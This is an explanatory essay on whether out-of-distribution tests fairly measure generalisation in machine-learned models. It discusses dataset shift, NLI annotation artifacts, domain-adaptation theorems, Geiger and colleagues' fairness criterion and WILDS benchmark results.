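# Whether out-of-distribution evaluation is a fair test of generalisation in machine-learned models

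## Training data, test data and what "fair" can mean

Out-of-distribution evaluation tests a machine-learned model on data that differ systematically from its training data. A learning algorithm adjusts the model until it reproduces the right answers on a large collection of examples, and users then rely on it for cases outside that collection, such as tomorrow's email or the next patient's scan. Researchers call success on these new cases generalisation. For a long time they measured it almost entirely with new examples of the same kind as the training examples. Tests with different kinds of examples have since become common, and models that scored very high on the older tests have often failed them. Researchers disagree about whether such a failure shows a flaw in the model or in the test.

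### The ordinary test

The ordinary procedure starts with one dataset, a collection of inputs paired with their correct answers. A researcher shuffles it, sets part of it aside and trains the model on the rest. The model's score is the share of the held-out part that it gets right. Many researchers split off another portion for choosing settings such as the length of training, so that the test portion stays untouched until the end. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. DARPA, the agency that funds American defence research, made this split the norm for the field in the late 1980s, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), after years of promises about machine translation and machine vision that had produced little.

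Why should a score on a few thousand held-out items inform anyone about items that nobody has collected yet? The answer depends on the idea of a distribution: the process that produces the examples, described by how likely each input and its correct answer are. Write it P(X, Y), with X for the input and Y for the answer, and let ℓ be a penalty, say 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a model f and n test items, the test error is the average penalty

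R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

while the quantity of interest is the average penalty over everything the distribution could produce,

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

Freiesleben and Zezulka set out when a model's accuracy on a test set is a sound estimate of its accuracy on new items from the same source. The test items must be independent of the model, so nobody may train on them. They must also be drawn separately from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 test items right. If these conditions hold, its accuracy on further items from that source is very probably between 88 and 92 percent, and a larger test set would narrow the range. If the training data come from the same source too, as they do after a random split, the test is called in-distribution, or IID (for "independent and identically distributed").

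The guarantee covers only that source. In *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) imagines a program that learns to translate English into French from United Nations documents. Testing it on new UN documents is in-distribution, but testing it on requests from ordinary users is not, because they use slang and write shorter or longer sentences. The program may well handle these requests, but its score on UN documents cannot establish that it will.

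### Three ways the data can change

An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples from a distribution that differs from the training distribution in a stated way, so that P_test(X, Y) ≠ P_train(X, Y). This difference is called the distribution shift. It has to be stated because almost any two distributions satisfy the inequality. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a random split is enough to produce an in-distribution test. The designer of an OOD test, however, has to choose a shift, describe it, and ask whether any model could cope with it.

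P(X, Y) is the product of P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(Y | X), how the answer depends on the input. It is also the product of P(Y), how common each answer is, and P(X | Y), what the inputs with a given answer look like. Shifts differ in which of these factors they change.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes but the rule relating inputs to answers stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the training photographs show a dog sitting in front of grass, while the test photograph shows a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The right answer is still "dog".

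The frequency of the answers can change instead, which many authors call prior probability shift. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) describe a model that learns to read handwritten digits from 0 to 9 and is then given only binary numbers. The zeros and ones look the same as before, but the other eight digits never appear. This kind of shift often matters, because a change in how common the answers are can alter the best guess for an ambiguous input. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a pandemic, during which the same symptoms make a disease more probable than they did the year before.

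Or the rule itself changes, and the usual name is concept shift. "It doesn't run" is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara, an example from Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of how researchers test language software. A model that has learned from software reviews alone will get the mascara wrong, although the sentence is the same letter for letter. (The names are a trap for readers of this literature. Hupkes and colleagues call the mascara case "label shift", a term that many others use for a change in the frequency of answers, and for that change González and colleagues list seven different names besides their own.)

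These shifts raise the question of fairness in different ways. If the same input has one correct answer in training and another in the test, it is hard to say what good generalisation would be. Hupkes and colleagues observe that researchers mostly treat this situation as a problem to remove, for instance by adding the product category to the input. The well-known challenge sets in language processing shift the inputs instead. The designer holds the rule constant, but several rules may fit the training data equally well and give different answers on the new inputs, in which case the training data do not determine which answer is right. Arjovsky states that nobody can solve OOD generalisation without assumptions about the task. Every OOD test therefore depends on a view of what should carry over from training.

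### The word "not"

An example from natural language inference shows what a random split can hide. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. There are three possible answers: entailment (if the premise is true, the hypothesis is definitely true), contradiction (it is definitely not true) and neutral (it might be true). To collect examples in bulk, the makers of two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, showed a premise to crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online, and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a typical set. The premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For entailment, the worker wrote that there are at least three people on the dock; for neutral,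 that the woman sells the sticks to help provide for her family; and for contradiction, that she is not taking money for any of the sticks.

The quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, and workers often did. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premises it could not do inference, yet it classified 67 percent of the SNLI test set correctly and about 53 percent of MultiNLI. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 35 percent. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of a contradiction, but none of the five words most typical of contradictions in MultiNLI occurs in more than 8 percent of them. Other clues included sentence length and vague nouns such as "animal", which workers favoured for entailments. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*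 (2026), negation words again head the list of features that a hypothesis-only model associates with contradiction.

A pattern of this sort is a shortcut. It predicts the answer in the training data, but it is not part of the task and can fail elsewhere. Linzen (2020) gives an example of such a failure in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* "The man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping", but a model that relies on the word "not" will answer "contradiction".

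A random split does not catch this. The same workers wrote the training and test items with the same habits, so a correlation in one part holds approximately in the other, and a model that exploits it scores higher. Some examples break the correlation, but they are rare. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that 1,521 of the 206,175 examples in one version of the MultiNLI training set are entailments that contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A test set of 10,000 pairs with the same proportions would have about 74 of them, and a model could get them all wrong and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. Collecting more test data from the same workers would only make the same measurement more precise.

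Exposing the shortcut requires changing the mix of test items so that the clue no longer predicts the answer. Gururangan and colleagues did a simple version of this by keeping only the test items that their premise-blind classifier had got wrong. The strongest of three inference models that they retrained scored 86.5 percent on the full SNLI test set and 72.7 percent on those items. Some of the drop may be because the remaining items are harder for anybody, but the overall score did not show this gap of almost fourteen points.

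### Task and benchmark, method and model

A benchmark can be a poor match for the task it is meant to test. A task is the skill a model is meant to have. A benchmark is a concrete dataset with a scoring rule, and *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds that a research community must adopt it as a shared basis for comparison. *Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) gives the example of a dataset of accurately captioned giraffe photographs, which may represent the task of describing giraffe pictures very well but is a poor sample of the task of describing pictures in general.

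An example can therefore lie outside the training distribution but still belong to the task. The LessWrong post *the true test dataset for a generalised task* bases its method on this. If the task is to describe how a program would run, one might train a model on Python code and test it on Java, but Java doesn't belong in the test if the task is only to describe Python programs. On this view, the programmer decides what the task includes, but that doesn't establish whether the learner could have inferred the intended task from the Python code.

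A score can be evidence about a learning method or about a finished model. Schlangen notes that in ordinary computing, a benchmark runs a fixed workload on a finished system built for some other purpose. Language benchmarks have usually supplied the training data as well, so they test how much of a skill a learning algorithm can pick up from a given dataset. But a hospital or translation agency choosing among finished models wants to know whether a model works, and a poor choice of training examples does not excuse a failure.

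Modern practice mixes the question of which model works best with the question of which learning method is better. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large general body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set for a particular purpose. Linzen compares two language models on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. T5 scored 88.9 percent, more than twenty points above BERT's score a few months earlier. The two had similar designs and training objectives, but Linzen estimates that T5 was pretrained on about 130 billion words and BERT on 3.3 billion. The ranking is useful to someone who needs a working model, but it is nearly worthless as a comparison of learning methods because T5 had about forty times as much pretraining text.

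### Three meanings of "fair"

People who call a test unfair may mean different things. One is that nobody could have learned the answers from the training data. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) use the word this way in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They argue that if the training data are not sufficient for the generalisation a test requires, a failure may come from "a data limitation that no model could overcome". For example, they object to an experiment on De Morgan's laws, the logical rules that connect "not" with "and" and "or", because its training data contained no instance of those laws. A test that meets their requirement is learnable, meaning that the training data, together with stated assumptions about the learner, determine its answers.

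Another complaint is that a test lacks validity, meaning that its score does not reflect the ability it is named after. A test can have either validity or learnability without the other. The SNLI test items resemble the training items as closely as a random split can make them, yet a classifier that is not given the premise gets two thirds of them right, so a high score is weak evidence of inference. The De Morgan experiment plainly tests logic, but the model was not taught that logic. Validity is also hard to check. Raji and colleagues quote Bowman and Dahl, who proposed criteria for good benchmarks, as knowing of no simple test for it.

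A comparison can also be unfair because one side had more preparation. Linzen calls comparisons between human annotators and language models "arguably unfair" because the models are first trained on hundreds of thousands of examples from the same source as the test, while the people rely on their general knowledge of the language. The person can have the advantage instead when a small model trained from scratch is compared with someone who has been reading for decades. Unequal pretraining also makes comparisons between models unfair, as does using the test data to select which version of a model to report. Yu and colleagues warn about this second practice.

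The disagreement over OOD tests starts with whether a model could have learned the answer from its training data. Geiger and colleagues hold that a failure can count against a model only if it could have. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) argues that this requirement is too strict, because people readily understand sentence structures they have never seen before. Others defend the tests because models always encounter unfamiliar data in real use, or because they want to measure a learner's inductive bias, meaning whatever makes it prefer one rule over others that fit its data equally well.

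## The objection: a test must be answerable from the training data

The worry that a test can require something that can't be learned from the training data is older than the paper by Geiger and colleagues. Learning theorists had already studied when a rule trained on one distribution (the source) will work on another (the target). They proved a guarantee that holds under certain conditions, and then proved that every learning algorithm needs those conditions.

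### From source error to target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, use the example of a spam filter that has learned from the mail of its current users and must now serve a new one. Let H be the set of rules that the learner can choose from, and let h be any rule in it. Their theorem puts a ceiling on the target error:

R_T(h) ≤ R_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

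R_S(h) is the share of the current users' mail that the rule gets wrong, and R_T(h) is the same for the new user's mail. (The full theorem has one more term, which allows for estimating d from a limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows.)

The divergence, d, measures the difference between the two streams of mail using the rules in H. Any two of these rules disagree on some fraction of the current users' mail and some fraction of the new user's, and d is twice the largest gap between these fractions for any pair of rules. Comparing the distributions directly, by finding the event whose probability changes most, also gives a valid ceiling. But nobody can estimate that quantity accurately from a finite sample, and it includes differences that don't affect how often any two rules in H disagree. The divergence avoids both problems, and a developer can estimate it without knowing which messages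 are spam, roughly by training a classifier to tell the two streams apart and measuring its accuracy.

The joint error, λ, concerns the answers. It is the source error plus the target error of the single rule in H that does best on both streams together.

To prove this, let h* be the best joint rule. On the new user's mail, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often there than on the current users' mail, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these bounds gives the ceiling.

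Suppose the filter misclassifies 5 percent of the current users' mail. The two rules whose disagreement rate changes most between the streams disagree on 10 percent of the current users' mail and 30 percent of the new user's, so half the divergence is 0.20. The best joint rule errs on 2 percent of one stream and 4 percent of the other, so λ, the sum of those error rates, is 0.06. The bound is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.31, so the filter will misclassify at most 31 percent of the new user's mail, and possibly far less.

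Suppose instead that newsletters make up 40 percent of all mail, that everyone receives the same ones, and that the current users call them spam while the new user wants them. Any rule then misclassifies each newsletter for either the current users or the new user, so the joint error is at least 0.40 and the ceiling at least 0.65. A filter that errs on only 5 percent of the current users' mail must block most newsletters, so its actual error on the new user's mail is at least 35 percent. The developer could not detect this from the unlabelled messages, which look exactly as they did before.

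### Two rules that fit the same data

The newsletter test is easy to call unfair because the same message has one right answer in training and another in the test. The judgement is harder when the right answer to each input stays the same. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues construct such a case in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), and a small version of it can be laid out along a ruler.

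The inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 11. The training data contain the odd numbers, all with the answer 0, and the test will use the even numbers. The learner chooses among threshold rules, which answer 1 to everything below some cut-off and 0 to everything else. Since odd and even numbers alternate, the numbers below any cut-off include at most one more of the six even numbers than of the six odd ones, so half the divergence between the training and test inputs is only 1/6. With more numbers alternating in the same way, it would be as small as one likes.

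There are two possibilities for the even numbers:

- In world A, the answer to all of them is 0.
- In world B, the answer to all of them is 1.

The training data and the test inputs are identical in both worlds, so seeing the test inputs in advance doesn't help the learner. It gets each even number right in one world and wrong in the other, so its error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, and it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. No algorithm can guarantee a lower expected error across both worlds than tossing a coin.

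A learner that answers 0 to everything has a source error of 0. In world A, the joint error λ is also 0, since the same rule fits every number, so the ceiling is 1/6. The learner's actual error there is 0. In world B, the lowest joint error a threshold rule can achieve is 5/6, for instance by putting the cut-off just above 0. The ceiling is then 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1, and the learner gets every test item wrong. Only the λ term differs between the worlds, and nobody can calculate it without the test answers.

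One might hope for more from a learner that makes good use of the unlabelled test inputs. A popular method is to reweight the training data, so that examples resembling the test inputs count for more. Suppose that the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the answer is 1 up to 0.7, then 0 up to 0.9, then 1 again. All the test inputs lie above 0.9. The threshold rule that fits the training data best has its cut-off at 0.7 and answers 0 to every test item. After reweighting, the learner moves the cut-off to 1 and answers 1 to every test item. If the right answer up there is still 1, reweighting has turned complete failure into complete success. If it has become 0, reweighting has done the reverse. The learner sees the same data either way. (In the second case the rule itself has changed, but the formal proof interleaves training and test points, as on the ruler, so that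 no input has two answers.)

The authors conclude that a constant rule, as in covariate shift, cannot guarantee success, even when combined with either a small divergence or a small joint error. This weakens the defence that an OOD test is fair because its designer held the rule constant, since the rule was also constant in each of worlds A and B.

### What an assumption buys

These impossibility theorems are worst-case results. Ben-David and colleagues remark that animals, people and machines plainly do learn across distributions, and that some relation between the two distributions must be the reason. A small divergence together with a small joint error is enough for such learning to succeed. In the ruler example, assuming that a single threshold rule is nearly right for both odd and even numbers rules out world B, which makes "answer 0" the correct conclusion to draw from the training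 data.

The spam filter relies on the assumption that people mostly agree about what spam is. Anyone who knows how people use email can judge whether this is plausible, though nothing in the unlabelled mail establishes it. The authors want assumptions of this kind, which an expert can judge, which a mathematician can state precisely, and which are enough for a guarantee. Few of the assumptions in use seem to them to meet all three requirements. Arjovsky describes a related difficulty. An assumption that is too strong will not hold even approximately in real problems, and one that is too weak makes no practical difference.

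Even when a strong assumption makes a test answerable in principle, the training set that comes with it may be too small. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the number of examples required can still grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled ones from the target, which are usually easy to obtain.

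An OOD test designer who counts a failure against a model should therefore explain what was supposed to make success possible. Most designers do this informally, if at all. Geiger and colleagues made the explanation checkable.

### A learner that fills in tables

Their method suits problems that one can solve by working up from the parts to the whole. To evaluate (2 + 3) × 4, a person adds 2 and 3 and then multiplies the result by 4. Geiger and colleagues represent such a procedure as a composition tree. The inputs sit at the leaves. Every node above them has a function, which takes the values of the nodes directly below and returns a value of its own. For a node a with children c₁ to cₘ,

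value(a) = Func_a(value(c₁), …, value(cₘ)),

and the value at the top of the tree is the answer.

They then define a very simple learner. It receives the shape of the tree and a set of training examples, each with the correct value at every node, not only at the top. It starts with an empty table for each function and, at each node of each example, records which values came in and which value came out. To answer a new question, it works up the tree and looks up each step in these tables. If an entry it needs is missing, it gives no answer.

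By their definition, a training set is fair if this baseline learner learns the intended function perfectly from it. This happens if the training set covers every combination of values that each function in the tree can receive. It need not include every complete input, so the ones left out can still test generalisation. Fairness alone doesn't make a test difficult, since training and testing on every possible input would also be fair. It is meant to guarantee that a test that is difficult for other reasons can still be passed.

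### Eight sentences

The authors illustrate the definition with eight sentences of elementary logic. T stands for true and F for false. The sign ¬ means "not" and reverses a truth value. The sign ε leaves a value as it is, and its only job is to give all the sentences the same form. The sign ⇒ means "implies", and an implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. Four sentences are for training and four for testing:

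| Set | Sentence | Value of the right side | Value of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | T ⇒ εF | F | F |
| Training | T ⇒ ¬F | T | T |
| Training | F ⇒ ¬T | F | T |
| Training | F ⇒ εT | T | T |
| Test | T ⇒ ¬T | F | F |
| Test | T ⇒ εT | T | T |
| Test | F ⇒ ¬F | T | T |
| Test | F ⇒ εF | F | T |

From the training sentences, the baseline learns complete tables for ε and ¬ applied to F and T, and for ⇒ with all four combinations of left and right values. The test sentence T ⇒ εT is not in the training data, but the baseline can evaluate it by looking up εT, which is T, and then T ⇒ T, which appeared in training as T ⇒ ¬F.

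If we now remove T ⇒ ¬F from the training set, we lose the entries for ¬F and "T implies T". The value of the test sentence T ⇒ εT depends on the second entry, which can't be worked out from the remaining training sentences. A learner may correctly suppose that "T implies T" is true. It may also suppose that it is false, in which case the whole sentence always has the opposite value to its left side, whatever the right side is. This rule fits the three remaining training sentences and is arguably simpler than the real one. The training data therefore don't determine the answer to T ⇒ εT, and a model that got it wrong would be marked down for a guess.

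The sentence F ⇒ ¬F can still be answered, even though the training data no longer gives the value of ¬F. That value must be T or F, and training has shown that F ⇒ T and F ⇒ F are both true, so the sentence is true either way. The baseline can't get this answer because it only looks up entries, but a learner that checked both cases would. The other two test sentences, T ⇒ ¬T and F ⇒ εF, use only entries that remain.

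After the removal, the training set is unfair by the definition, even though only one of the four test answers has become underdetermined. This is because the definition applies to the training set as a whole rather than to each question. A benchmark designer who found such a gap could drop the affected question or restore the missing example without abandoning the test.

The values at the intermediate nodes matter as well. Even with all four training sentences restored, a learner told only whether each complete sentence is true could suppose that ε turns everything into F. This false belief fits all four sentences but gives the wrong answer to T ⇒ εT. The same sentences can therefore be fair or unfair training data, depending on how much the learner is told about each one.

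### A fair test that most models failed

The real experiment used natural language inference, where the possible answers are entailment, contradiction and neutral. Geiger's lecture slides, *Evaluating NLU Models with Harder Generalization Tasks*, describe how the experiment was designed. An ordinary random split of artificial sentences had been much easier than expected. Every combination of quantifiers, modifiers and negation occurred in training, so a model could succeed by memorising them. Geiger then wrote a simple baseline by hand and built a restricted dataset that this baseline could solve perfectly.

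The sentences resemble "every tall kid happily kicks every rock". Each has two quantifiers from a list of four ("every", "not every", "some" and "no"), an optional negation and optional modifiers. There are a hundred words to choose from for each noun, verb, adjective and adverb. These choices allow more than 10²⁶ pairs of premise and hypothesis. An automatic theorem prover supplied the correct answers.

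The baseline must learn entries for pairs of words, one from the premise and one from the hypothesis. For example, "animal" is a broader term than "dog", so the premise "every animal eats" entails the hypothesis "some dog eats" (given that there are dogs). If the quantifiers are swapped, the hypothesis "every dog eats" entails the premise "some animal eats". The pair every/some therefore has its own table, which converts the relation between the parts into a relation between the wholes. A fair training set must include examples of each such pair applied to every relation it can take as input.

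Geiger and colleagues drew 500,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples. They used the smallest variety of training material that still counted as fair, and confirmed that the baseline learned a perfect solution from it. Since the baseline receives the intermediate values, they also trained each neural network to predict the relations between the phrases inside each pair of sentences. The three answers were equally common, so random guessing would score about 33 percent. These are the average accuracies over five runs:

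| Model | Training (%) | Test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the word vectors | 88.0 | 54.0 |
| Separate tree for each sentence | 67.0 | 53.7 |
| LSTM, which reads the words in order | 98.4 | 52.5 |
| LSTM with attention | 73.7 | 47.3 |
| Joint tree for both sentences (CompTreeNN) | 99.7 | 80.2 |
| Joint tree, richer combining function (CompTreeNTN) | 99.9 | 90.3 |

The first four are standard designs. The last two were made for this task, with the alignment of premise and hypothesis built in, and even they did not get a perfect score.

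This result shows that the objection doesn't excuse every failure. The plain LSTM got 98 percent of its training examples right and 52.5 percent of the test. Missing information can't explain the gap, because a table-filling program extracted everything it needed from the same examples. Doubling the size of the word vectors hardly changed the results. The paper attributes the failure to the architecture. Three of the standard models compress each sentence into a single vector before comparing the two, although the reasoning requires comparing them phrase by phrase. The LSTM with attention can match individual words, but it can't repeat the matching at the level of phrases and clauses.

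Two years later, a general-purpose model did much better. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the language model BERT on the hardest fair version of the task. It reached 88.5 percent, while an LSTM they trained from scratch reached 46.3 percent. BERT has no built-in alignment of the two sentences, so an ordinary architecture can learn the task. But BERT had also been pretrained on a large amount of English text, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of its architecture from that of pretraining.

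### Tests that leave entries blank

Geiger and colleagues call two earlier tests of logical reasoning unfair. Both tests use Samuel Bowman's dataset from *Can recursive neural tensor networks learn logical reasoning?* (2013). The dataset has about 12,000 pairs of short sentences, such as "some dog mobile" and "some puppy mobile", in a simplified English with six quantifiers. The pairs fall into about 200 groups, each an instance of one pattern of reasoning.

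Bowman's SUBCLASS-OUT experiment leaves out of the training set every example that combines a given pair of quantifiers with a given relation. One entry in one of the baseline's tables is therefore blank, and the test requires that entry. PAIR-OUT leaves out every example with the given pair, so the whole table is blank.

The other test is Veldhoen and Zuidema's experiment on De Morgan's laws. "All puppies bark" is equivalent to "no puppy doesn't bark". "Bark" and "not bark" are exact opposites, so the table for all/no has to map this opposition to an equivalence. Veldhoen and Zuidema held out for testing the only sentences in the dataset that filled this entry.

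Bowman's paper, however, reports largely good results. The network reasoned perfectly with familiar patterns and generalised well to unfamiliar ones in all but a few cases. If the test were unfair because no model could overcome the lack of data, the network should not have done so well. The definition shows only that the table-filling baseline could not have passed. A model with different inductive biases may fill the blank correctly, for example because it treats similar quantifiers alike. Its success is then evidence about those biases, but its failure would have shown only that it filled the blank differently from the designer.

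A benchmark designer may also leave something out of the training data without meaning to test it. COGS is a widely used benchmark in which a model translates simple English sentences into logical formulas. Each variable in a formula is numbered by the position of a word in the sentence. Some test sentences nest more clauses inside one another than any training sentence does ("Noah knew that Emma said that John saw that the cat painted"). These sentences are longer, so their formulas can contain numbers that are new to the model, or familiar numbers in new places. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) point out in *ReCOGS* that renaming the variables throughout a formula does not change its meaning, but the scoring rule accepts only an exact match. Deleting the redundant characters in front of each number raised one network's score from 62 to 81 percent on a different part of the benchmark, where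 familiar names appear in new roles. Part of the apparent failure to understand sentences was therefore a failure to reproduce a notation, but only part, because their revised benchmark is still very hard for the models they trained.

### "Asleep" and the lesson of a gap

A gap in the training data can itself be informative. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) argue that parts of COGS are unfair for this reason, and they give an example from English adjectives. Most adjectives can come after "is" or before a noun, as in "the cat is sleepy" and "the sleepy cat". A benchmark designer might therefore show a model an adjective only after "is" and then test whether the model accepts it before a noun. The model should accept "the sleepy cat", but English speakers say "the cat is asleep" and never "the asleep cat". If an adjective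 occurs only after "is" in the training set, the data are consistent with it behaving like either "sleepy" or "asleep".

Human speakers settle such cases partly by noticing what they don't hear. Linguists call this statistical preemption. A speaker who keeps hearing one form where another would have made sense infers that the other is wrong. This is how children learn that the past tense of "go" is "went" and not "goed". *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Boyd and Goldberg in which people avoided putting invented adjectives of the same type as "asleep" before a noun, just as they avoid "the asleep cat". The restriction comes from these words' origin as prepositional phrases, which few speakers are likely to know. Meaning doesn't obviously explain it either, because "the sleeping cat" is fine.

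A gap in the training data is stronger evidence of a rule when there is more data around it. Suppose that an ordinary adjective appears before its noun half the time, and that each use is independent of the others. If a learner has seen a new adjective three times, always after "is", the chance of this happening with an ordinary adjective is one in eight, so the pattern is only weak evidence that the new adjective is different. After twenty such uses the chance is about one in a million, and a learner that still treats the adjective as ordinary is ignoring strong evidence. An OOD test built by removing every example of a construction from a large training set gives the learner the same kind of evidence that the construction is forbidden, even though the designer only meant to hold it back for later.

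A cautious model may therefore fail the test because it drew a reasonable conclusion. Bonial and colleagues found that even the largest language models they tested did not show the caution that people show with invented words. But the test is still flawed, because a benchmark that rewards extending every pattern can score a model that would say "the asleep cat" above one that has learned something true about English.

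### Fair to which learner?

The obvious reply is that the verdict depends on which baseline learner Geiger and colleagues chose. They call a training set fair when that learner can master the task from it. Their learner receives the correct tree in advance, which specifies how the problem breaks down into parts. A learner that memorised complete sentences would need all eight logical sentences in training, leaving nothing to test, while one with the meanings of "implies" and "not" built in would need none of them.

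For example, the paper's appendix explains how to work out the tables for "no" and "not every" from those for "every" and "some", by treating "no" as "not some". A learner that made the same connection could fill many entries for which the baseline needs examples. Removing those examples would make the training set unfair by the definition, even though this learner wouldn't need them.

The reply is right about unfair tests. The baseline's failure doesn't show that every learner must fail, and Bowman's results suggest that some won't. Someone who calls a test unfair should say which assumptions the model would have needed to pass it, and why it was unreasonable to expect the model to have them.

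It does much less damage to the case for fair tests. When the baseline scores 100 percent, the data contained everything that at least one learner needed, whatever one thinks of the choice of baseline. Another model's failure can still be explained by its lack of the baseline's assumptions. The LSTMs, for example, did not have the joint tree built in. Geiger and colleagues would probably accept this, since they concluded that the architecture was wrong for the task.

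A better definition would not avoid this choice either. In the ruler example, the odd numbers determine nothing about the even ones without an assumption about how the two are related. Any claim that training data do or do not settle an answer rests on an assumption of this kind. Geiger and colleagues at least state theirs openly, so others can inspect it and object.

The more serious limitation is that few tasks allow a proof that the training set is fair. The authors could give one because they had written the language themselves and could list every function and value. Nobody has such a list for photographs, medical scans or English, where a word like "asleep" can break a pattern for reasons that go back centuries. For those tasks, a designer can argue that the training data were sufficient but cannot prove it.

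## The reply from practice: models are used on data unlike their training data

Hospitals, ecologists and software companies rely every day on models trained on collections of photographs, scans or sentences, though designers can rarely prove that such a collection contains everything a model needs to learn. Defenders of OOD tests start from this reliance. They argue that people use a model to do a task, such as finding tumours. These users did not choose the training set, and few of them know what is in it. The developer sampled the task using whatever data was available. A test should therefore check the task itself, including the parts that the sample missed.

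### How the sample and the task come apart

Some gaps in the sample come from how people collect it. Tamang and colleagues give the example of someone who compiles a set of handwritten characters and discards the illegible ones. Some characters are more likely than others to be illegible, so the set contains too few of them. Other gaps appear after the data is collected. A model that predicts electricity demand from past usage, temperature and humidity starts to fail when the climate changes or people adopt renewable energy, and collecting the old data more carefully would not have prevented this. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may later be given a picture of a fox.

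Sometimes people use a model outside the place its training data came from. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) mentions a tool for assessing criminal risk that developers trained on several hundred defendants in Ohio. Officials eventually used it throughout the United States.

If the sample and the task can differ this much, one might want the test to be as different from the training data as the task permits. This is the reasoning behind the proposal, mentioned earlier, to train a model on Python programs and test it on Java. An ordinary test set doesn't expose habits that work throughout the training distribution, such as relying on the word "not" in the inference data. A developer who wants a model to describe how any program would run could train it on Python and C++, use some Lisp to choose its settings, and keep Java for the final test. Ideally the developer would hold back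 several such sets and use each about once, since a test set becomes less informative with repeated tuning.

If a model trained only on Python code describes Java programs correctly, that is strong evidence of generalisation, because habits that work only in Python can't explain it. A failure is harder to interpret. In current versions of Python, 7 / 2 gives 3.5, while in Java it gives 3, because Java discards the remainder when it divides whole numbers. Python code alone doesn't show this, so 3.5 is a sensible guess for the model to make, and Geiger and colleagues would call the question unfair. But a programmer who asked what the Java program would print still gets a wrong answer.

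### New hospitals, new cameras, later years

Koh and colleagues built WILDS, a set of ten benchmarks, because researchers were mostly studying artificial shifts, such as recolouring handwritten digits or training models on cartoons and testing them on photographs. Such experiments isolate one change, but a model that performs well under one kind of shift may not perform well under another. The WILDS team worked with specialists in each field to choose shifts that arise in real use.

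In the tumour benchmark, the model must decide whether a small square cut from an image of lymph-node tissue contains tumour. The tissue comes from patients whose breast cancer may have spread. The images come from five hospitals. Some hospitals supply the training data and a different one supplies the test data. Hospitals stain tissue before examining it under a microscope, and earlier research suggests that differences in staining account for most of the variation between hospitals.

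The wildlife benchmark has about 203,000 photographs from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement. The model must identify the species, and the test photographs come from cameras that supplied none of the training data. The background, angle, lighting and mix of animals vary from camera to camera.

The table gives the results of ordinary training on these two benchmarks and three others:

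| Task | New in the test | Measure | Comparison score | Score under the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumour tissue | Hospital | Accuracy (%) | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Identify animals | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Locate heads of wheat | Country | Accuracy (%) | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Classify land use from satellite images | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region (%) | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Complete Python code | Codebase | Accuracy on class and method names (%) | 75.4 | 67.9 |

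(Macro F1 combines how many of a species' photographs the model finds with how often it is right when it names that species, then averages over species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one.)

Half of the squares in the tumour dataset contain tumour, so guessing would score 50 percent. At the new hospital, the model kept less than half of its advantage over guessing. The size of the drop is uncertain because scores at the new hospital varied by about six percentage points between training runs.

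How to interpret these gaps depends on the comparison scores. For tumours, animals and code, the comparison uses new items from the hospitals, cameras and codebases that supplied the training data, so the gap could simply mean that the new setting is harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat, which grows more densely in some regions than in others. Densely packed heads are hard to tell apart, so a model could score lower on a new country's fields even if it had trained only on those fields. For wheat and land use, they therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included data from the new setting, and tested both models on that setting. The second model's score is the comparison score in the table. The test was equally hard for both models, so the difference of almost 14 points for wheat comes from their training data.

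This control also helps with the worry about learnability. If one model can do well on both the old and the new data, the two settings don't contradict each other as they did in the newsletter example. This doesn't show that the original training data alone are enough to identify the rule that works in both, because the second model, unlike the first, was trained on examples from the new setting.

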